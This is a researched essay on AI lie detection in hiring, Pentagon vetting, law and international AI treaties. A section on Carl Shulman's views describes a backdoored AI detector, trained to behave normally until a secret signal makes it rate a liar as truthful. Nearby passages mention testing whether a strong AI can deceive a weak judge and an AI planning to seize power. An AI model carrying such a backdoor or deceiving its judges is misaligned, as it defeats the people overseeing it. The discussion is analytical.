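Employers have less reason than border officers to worry about false positives. If 200 people apply for five jobs, an employer that wrongly rejects 30 honest applicants can still fill every post, and the harm falls on the rejected applicants. They may be rejected repeatedly if other employers use the same product, because whatever made them fail once is likely to make them fail again.

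Figures from real customers are rare, but Neuro-ID has published some. Its software scores people who apply online for loans and other services, looking for signs of fraud in their mouse movements and keystrokes. In a case study of 20,000 applications to a shopping website, fewer than half of the applicants with the lowest scores turned out to be fraudulent, and only about 10% of those in a somewhat higher band were a fraud risk. The company sensibly advises clients to combine the score with other information. Scores like these can help a company decide whom to check, but a company that relied on them alone would reject many honest people.

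### HireVue and the CVS lawsuit

HireVue sells video interviews, which it did not market as a lie detector. Applicants record answers to set questions, and employers can have software score the recordings for qualities that supposedly predict success in the job. For several years the software analyzed faces as well as words. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. EPIC called the scoring unfair to applicants, who could not find out how it worked or contest it, and accused HireVue of misleading the public about its use of face analysis.

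HireVue, which had judged job applicants partly on their faces, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis added little to its predictions.

In a later Massachusetts lawsuit, Brendan Baker argued that an interview of this kind still counted as a lie detector. He had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS through a HireVue interview with questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" Baker alleged that CVS used software to analyze applicants' faces and voices and judge their honesty. Massachusetts bans lie detectors in hiring and defines them to include any device or written examination used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion on a person's honesty. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and the parties later settled, so no court decided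 whether Baker was right.

The Massachusetts definition covers both general integrity scores and verdicts that a particular answer is a lie. This seems right from the applicant's side, since either can keep an honest person from getting the job. But the definition could also cover old-fashioned personality questionnaires, which many people would not call lie detectors.

### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

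US federal agencies give tens of thousands of polygraph tests a year to screen employees, and the Pentagon hopes to automate part of the work. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* attributes the effort, then called Polygraph+, to a backlog of security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now calls it Polygraph Next and wants $30.3 million for it over five years. This includes $6.42 million in 2027 and similar sums each year through 2031, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*.

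The budget document lists automated scoring that uses machine learning, tools to help examiners decide, and "standoff sensing", which measures the body without attaching anything to it. The agency would use these tools to vet staff and to look for insiders who might leak or spy. In 2023 the Pentagon chose two companies, Presage Technologies and Altec Research, to build prototypes. Presage says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec tracks head movement, skin temperature and facial pore activity.

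Contactless sensing would make tests quicker, but also easier to carry out without people's knowledge. It has a poor record in lie detection. A 2008 report by the JASON panel reviewed remote sensors including radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking, and found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none of them mature, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2021). Cameras have improved greatly since then, but a more exact pulse reading can't show whether a person's heart is racing from guilt or fear.

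The case for automated scoring is stronger, because a program applies the same rule to every chart, whatever the examiner suspects. But a program trained on examiners' past verdicts, or on confessions that followed a failed test, will repeat the examiners' mistakes.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a second MIT Technology Review article, reports criticism from three academics. Kyri Kotsoglou of Northumbria Law School thought the project was misguided because it tries to turn something complex into something tangible. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University said people who know how such a test works can beat it. Marion Oswald, a law professor, feared that officials would use the new tools more as a psychological prop than as science, and linked the project to the administration's worries about leaks and loyalty.

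Those worries have already led to more testing. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken polygraph tests after news stories about depleted weapons stocks. The polygraph suits leak inquiries better than general vetting because the examiner can ask about one specific act. But if one of the 50 was the source and 16% of honest people fail the test, as in the earlier example, about eight innocent officers would fail.

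Presentation slides from July described AI tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026) put critics' concerns to the agency and published its reply on 5 October in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* The agency said that its current research does not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial expressions, micro-expressions or voice analysis, though it will keep watching those fields. It did not address other AI models in the slides that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing. ExecutiveGov listed language analysis among the technologies in the programme's original call for prototypes.

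The exclusions remove the techniques with some of the weakest evidence. The remaining techniques are largely a polygraph with new sensors and a new scoring method.

Congress had not approved the money when Stanciuc wrote in late September. The House had passed its annual defense authorization bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but authorization bills set policy and spending limits without providing funds. Appropriations bills provide the funds, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November.

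### From a face to a feeling to a lie

Some of these products rely on emotion recognition software, which infers feelings or intentions from the face, voice or other bodily data. To detect a lie, the software must infer a feeling from this data and then infer a lie from the feeling, and either inference can be wrong.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined the first inference in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review that drew on more than 1,000 studies. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl when concentrating or confused. A program that treats a scowl as anger will therefore miss most anger and wrongly label some people angry. Later that year the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions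 about people's lives. In 2021 its co-founder Kate Crawford compared the technology to the polygraph in *Nature* and argued for legal protection against unproven uses of it.

Other researchers think that faces carry more information than this. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. Even so, an employer may learn little about one nervous applicant from an average pattern across millions of videos.

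Even a system that recognized emotions perfectly would still have to infer from them whether someone was lying. Meijer says scientists have been able to measure emotions for decades, but that it is hard to know what they mean, since honest people can also be nervous under questioning.

Warner replies that critics misunderstand correlation. If bodily changes had no correlation with lying, he says, no test could tell liars from honest people. He is right that a detector doesn't need a theory of emotion, and O'Shea makes much the same argument for Silent Talker. A program could learn to link eye movements directly to lies without identifying any feeling. But then its makers can't use psychology to explain why it should work on new people, so they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions. EyeDetect did poorly in its government tests, and the published results for Silent Talker come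 from only small groups. A correlation found in a laboratory can also disappear when everyone being tested is frightened.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an applicant or employee take a lie detector test. The Act defines lie detectors to include polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty, a definition that very probably covers EyeDetect.

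Federal, state and local governments are exempt, so police departments can test recruits. Private employers may test applicants for certain jobs in security firms and in companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. They may also test an employee they reasonably suspect of involvement in a theft or similar loss, but they may not fire the employee over the result without other evidence. These private exemptions allow only the polygraph, so an armoured-car company may polygraph a guard but may not use an AI lie detector that records other signals, even if the AI is more accurate.

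Programs that judge honesty from words may fall outside the federal law. The Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector, even if a machine scores them. A company selling software that analyzes interview transcripts could argue that its product is such a test. The argument would be weaker in Massachusetts, where the state's definition expressly includes written examinations.

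The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates as well as employees. They also limit it to inferences from biometric data, meaning physical or behavioural data such as a person's face, voice or typing pattern. The ban does not cover software that analyses only the content of a written answer.

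It is less clear whether the ban covers a program that analyzes a face and reports only "deceptive". The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", and a liar intends to mislead. But the workplace ban mentions only emotions, and elsewhere the Act lists polygraph-like tools separately from emotion recognition, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference. It would be hard to argue that the ban doesn't cover a product that measures fear to judge whether someone is lying, because that product infers an emotion. A product like Silent Talker might escape the ban because its makers can't say what it detects. It would still be subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI in recruitment.

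In the EU, police, migration, asylum and border authorities may use polygraphs and similar AI tools if other laws permit it. The EU AI Act classes these tools as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, use suitable training data, document accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

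The Act's preamble justifies the workplace ban partly by the weak science of emotion recognition and partly by employers' power over workers. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker facing a border official, so it is hard to see why the Act bans the technology in workplaces but only regulates it at borders.

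## Lie detection between states and its effect on trust

Unlike job applicants and travellers, who can rarely refuse a test without losing the job or being unable to travel, governments can refuse, so lie detection would become an accepted part of diplomacy only if both sides wanted it. The argument that they might is that rival states pass up agreements that would benefit both, such as limits on weapons, because neither can tell whether the other means to keep its word. On this argument, a detector that both trusted would show whether each side was sincere, so states would make more agreements and keep more of them.

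According to an episode summary on the Center for Humane Technology's *All episodes* page, nuclear rivals could not rely on each other's promises until they built the technology to verify them, and the United States and China are now in a similar position over AI. But the nuclear technology verified warheads and uranium, and did not require anyone to judge whether a leader was sincere.

People hoped for a reliable test of sincerity before today's AI existed. An essay for Edge, an online magazine of ideas, predicted that scientists would almost surely learn to tell whether people were honestly reporting their thoughts and memories. It called this a very modest advance on the brain imaging of the time. Semrau's fMRI scans suggest that the advance is harder to achieve than that, but a much better detector may still arrive, so it is worth considering what one could do for a treaty.

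### Carl Shulman's AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, suggested in a 2024 interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that AI advisers could help governments work out the intentions of other states and leaders, and negotiate deals with them. Shulman proposed better analysis of evidence and did not suggest testing the leaders themselves. Each government would still need a reason to trust the adviser.

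Shulman thinks each government could fairly easily train its own AI adviser to detect lies once everyone knows how to build such systems. This is harder earlier, when one state is well ahead. The weaker state can't build an equally good adviser, and the stronger one may not want to hand over its own, since the software provides much of its bargaining power.

Shulman proposes cross-examination as a partial solution. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker state's AI could question the stronger state's AI under strict rules, such as requirements to stay consistent and to commit to a hypothesis before running an experiment. Researchers could test the rules beforehand by rewarding a strong AI for deceiving a weak judge and seeing whether it succeeds. They can order an AI to lie thousands of times and check the result each time, which they can't do with human diplomats.

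In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Shulman discussed at length lie detectors that would read the inner workings of AI systems rather than people. Patel asked whether a person who got a shock after every detected lie would just become a better liar. Shulman replied that polygraphs pick up bodily signs "that people can control".

Shulman's argument about rival states relies on shared evidence of danger. If experiments showed that an AI was planning to seize power, each government would want to prevent that and would know that the other had the same reason to. Shulman said that governments can't always know what a rival is thinking, but they can see the situation it faces. This reasoning works best when a danger threatens both sides, and much less well when a rival could gain by cheating, which is when a lie detector would be most welcome.

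### Who builds the detector

Shulman warns that a developer can train an AI model to behave normally until it detects a secret signal. In a lie detector, the signal might be a phrase or gesture that makes the program rate a lying official as truthful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and retrain the model from scratch to confirm that they get the same one. Shulman thought this would help but not be enough, since people have managed to hide flaws in software even when anyone could read its code.

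Openness also makes the test easier to beat, because a government with its own copy of the detector could have its officials rehearse their lies until they passed. Keeping the detector secret would prevent this, but would give the other side less reason to trust it. Counting computer chips is less vulnerable to this problem, because a state that knows exactly how inspectors count still has to hide the chips.

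Each state could instead use its own detector on the other's officials. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach to verification in general, with the United States and China each running an independent effort using satellites and other sources. A government that alleges a violation can publish a satellite photograph, but if its evidence is a lie detector score, others have to trust a machine that the government built itself. A government that wanted to abandon the talks could also simply claim that the other side's officials had failed the test.

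The detector's developers would also need a large collection of officials' statements about secret policy, each labelled honest or dishonest. Governments are unlikely to supply one.

### What a sincere answer leaves out

In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told its members that defecting Cuban pilots had bombed Cuba's airfields. The CIA had organised the raid, but Stevenson believed its cover story, so he would have passed even a perfect lie detector test. If diplomats regularly faced such tests, governments would have a reason to keep more of them ignorant, which would make those diplomats worse at negotiating.

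Testing heads of government would reduce this problem, since they usually know more. But a treaty has to last even when leaders change their minds or leave office. Richard Nixon may have been sincere in 1972 when he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could not have learned from testing him that George W. Bush would withdraw from the treaty in 2002.

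Repeating the test every year would catch some changes of mind, but it would also produce more false alarms. With the 16% false positive rate used earlier, an honest leader who took five tests would have a 58% chance of failing at least one, if the errors were independent.

A detector looks more useful for short-term assurances, such as a statement during a crisis that no attack is under way. Patel remarked to Shulman that war is most likely when one side is serious and the other side thinks the threat is a bluff. A trusted detector could prevent that mistake, but it could also expose real bluffs, and nuclear deterrence may depend partly on threats that a leader would not carry out. A government that relies on such threats would be foolish to let a rival test its leader, even if it intended to keep all its treaties.

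### What errors would do to a negotiation

Suppose a government tests 20 honest officials from the other side. If each has a 16% chance of failing and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 97% (1 − 0.84^20). Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance would be about 18%.

In practice, errors would probably be correlated, because a hostile room or a bad translation could affect the whole delegation. In the extreme case, where all 20 members pass or fail together, the chance of a false alarm would be only 16%.

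If the two governments agreed to ignore a few failures, they could still detect a delegation in which everyone was lying, but not one with a single liar. On the original assumptions, about three of 20 honest officials would fail. If the test catches 80% of liars, about 16 of 20 lying officials would fail. But few people know about a secret weapons programme, so perhaps only one of the 20 would be lying. The expected number of failures would then rise only from 3.2 to about 3.8, which nobody would notice.

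An imperfect detector could also prevent good agreements. Suppose that being cheated would cost a government nine times what it would gain from an honest agreement, so that it signs only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 10%. It tests the rival's leader with the same detector:

| Suspicion before the test | After a pass | After a fail | Effect of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
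| 5% | 1% | 21% | A fail stops an agreement it would have signed |
| 25% | 7% | 63% | A pass allows an agreement it would have refused |
| 50% | 19% | 83% | None: it refuses either way |

The detector helps rivals that are moderately suspicious of each other, does not help governments that deeply distrust each other, and harms those that mostly trust each other. If one government thinks there is a 5% chance that the other's leader is lying, it would expect the leader to fail the test about 19% of the time, and in about four out of five of those cases the leader would have been honest.

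### Counting chips and interviewing engineers

Arms control has mostly avoided judging whether states are sincere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War. Under the agreements reached in the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

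Proposals for AI treaties follow this model, concentrating on the specialised chips needed to train advanced systems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors visiting declared data centres to check chip identifiers and activity logs, and to confirm that total computing power is below an agreed limit. Inspectors could also visit chip factories or stay at some sites permanently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes inspecting only the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

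Checks on AI chips can catch a leader who signs an agreement sincerely and later changes course, because the new policy still needs chips. They also don't depend on what any official knows. Their main weakness is that they can miss hidden activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI systems which developers keep secret and use only internally are harder to monitor than those they release.

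Employees may know about such systems, and the same survey proposes that international inspectors interview people who work on AI, in neutral locations and with guarantees of privacy and safety. It also proposes protection for whistleblowers, including asylum, and reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance. There is a precedent for such interviews in nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already talks to scientists and employees as well as visiting sites.

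If lie detection has any place in a treaty, it is probably in interviews like these. An engineer may know firsthand whether a company trained an undeclared system, and inspectors can ask about that specific act. They could treat a failed test as a reason to visit a building, so a false positive would lead to a wasted trip rather than the end of the treaty. If satellites had found a secret site, inspectors might also use a concealed information test, which would present the site's name among five others. Only people who knew about the site should recognise its name.

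Lie detection could silence the people the interviews are meant to help. An engineer who wants to report a violation has to trust the inspectors, and may not want to be wired to a lie detector or filmed by one. Honest engineers who failed the test could also suffer, because their own government might wonder what they had been hiding.

### How people respond to a machine's accusation

An official would still have to decide what to do with the detector's result. Two experiments on members of the public give some idea of how people make that decision.

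For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people online to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Writers could earn £2 if a reader believed the false one. The researchers trained a detector on 1,536 of these statements. It was right 67% of the time, but it flagged 47% of the true statements as lies, along with 81% of the false ones.

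Each of 2,040 other people then judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and they earned 50p for a correct answer. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no detector and another always saw its verdict. A third could buy the verdict for 5p. People in the last group could also ask to buy it, but the researchers then withheld it, to find out whether people who want a lie detector are more accusing to begin with. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

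| Group | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict withheld from those who asked | 118 | 55 | 63 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Without a detector, people made accusations in only 19% of cases, even though they knew half of the statements were lies. The detector raised this to between 30% and 32%. When people could buy the detector's verdict, about a third asked for it. Of those who asked and saw a "lie" verdict, 85% made an accusation, compared with 40% of people who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it.

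The people who asked for the verdict don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. When the researchers withheld it, 28% of those who had asked made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked were more likely to believe that the detector was better than people at spotting lies and that it seldom accused anyone falsely. The second belief was badly wrong, because the detector mislabelled nearly half of all true statements.

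Von Schenk and colleagues infer that people who would not have asked for the verdict ignored it when it was shown to them. The accusation rates fit this explanation well. But if it is right, showing everyone the verdict should have produced similar results to offering it for sale, so the lower number of wrong accusations when everyone saw it may have been due to chance.

In the other experiment, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged ten statements about subjects such as operations and car accidents. Each statement came with a verdict and a confidence level, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had actually generated the verdicts without an AI, so that they would be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants which accuracy to expect.

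They scored the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the measure that the National Research Council used for the polygraph. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The more accurate imaginary detector scored 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76, so they would have done much better by copying it. The less accurate one scored 0.54 and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, which is not a significant difference.

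People mostly went wrong by rejecting accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better detector's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "truth", but moved its "truth" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". The more confident an accusation was, the further people moved from it, although Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to a good detector when it was more confident. This may be partly because each participant's slider started in the middle of the scale, far from any confident verdict. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people's corrections did not grow in the same way for confident "truth" verdicts.

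Whether people asked for a verdict could explain the difference between the two experiments. In the first, people who asked for one usually followed it, while those who saw one without asking mostly resisted accusations. In the second, everyone saw the verdicts without asking. A government that orders a lie detector test has asked for a verdict, so it may be more likely to believe an accusation than most of these participants were.

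Diplomats differ from the online volunteers in other ways that make predictions difficult. The volunteers judged strangers for small sums and never had to deal with them again. A diplomat has reason to be cautious, because accusing a foreign minister of lying may wreck a negotiation, but can also consult colleagues and intelligence reports. The volunteers' reluctance to accuse fits the theory that people assume honesty by default, but rival governments may assume dishonesty. They might then believe every "lie" verdict and attribute every "truth" verdict to good coaching. Neither experiment tested people who already distrusted each other. Like treaty promises, though, the weekend plans in the first experiment were statements about what someone intended to do.

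Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that organisations may first use lie detectors on outsiders, because people tolerate suspicion of outsiders more easily than of colleagues. They also imagine video calls in which software warns a negotiator that the other side seems insincere. A government would not need a treaty or anyone's consent to use such software, and could also run it on recordings of a rival's speeches. The rival would not know that it had failed a test, so it could not challenge the result.
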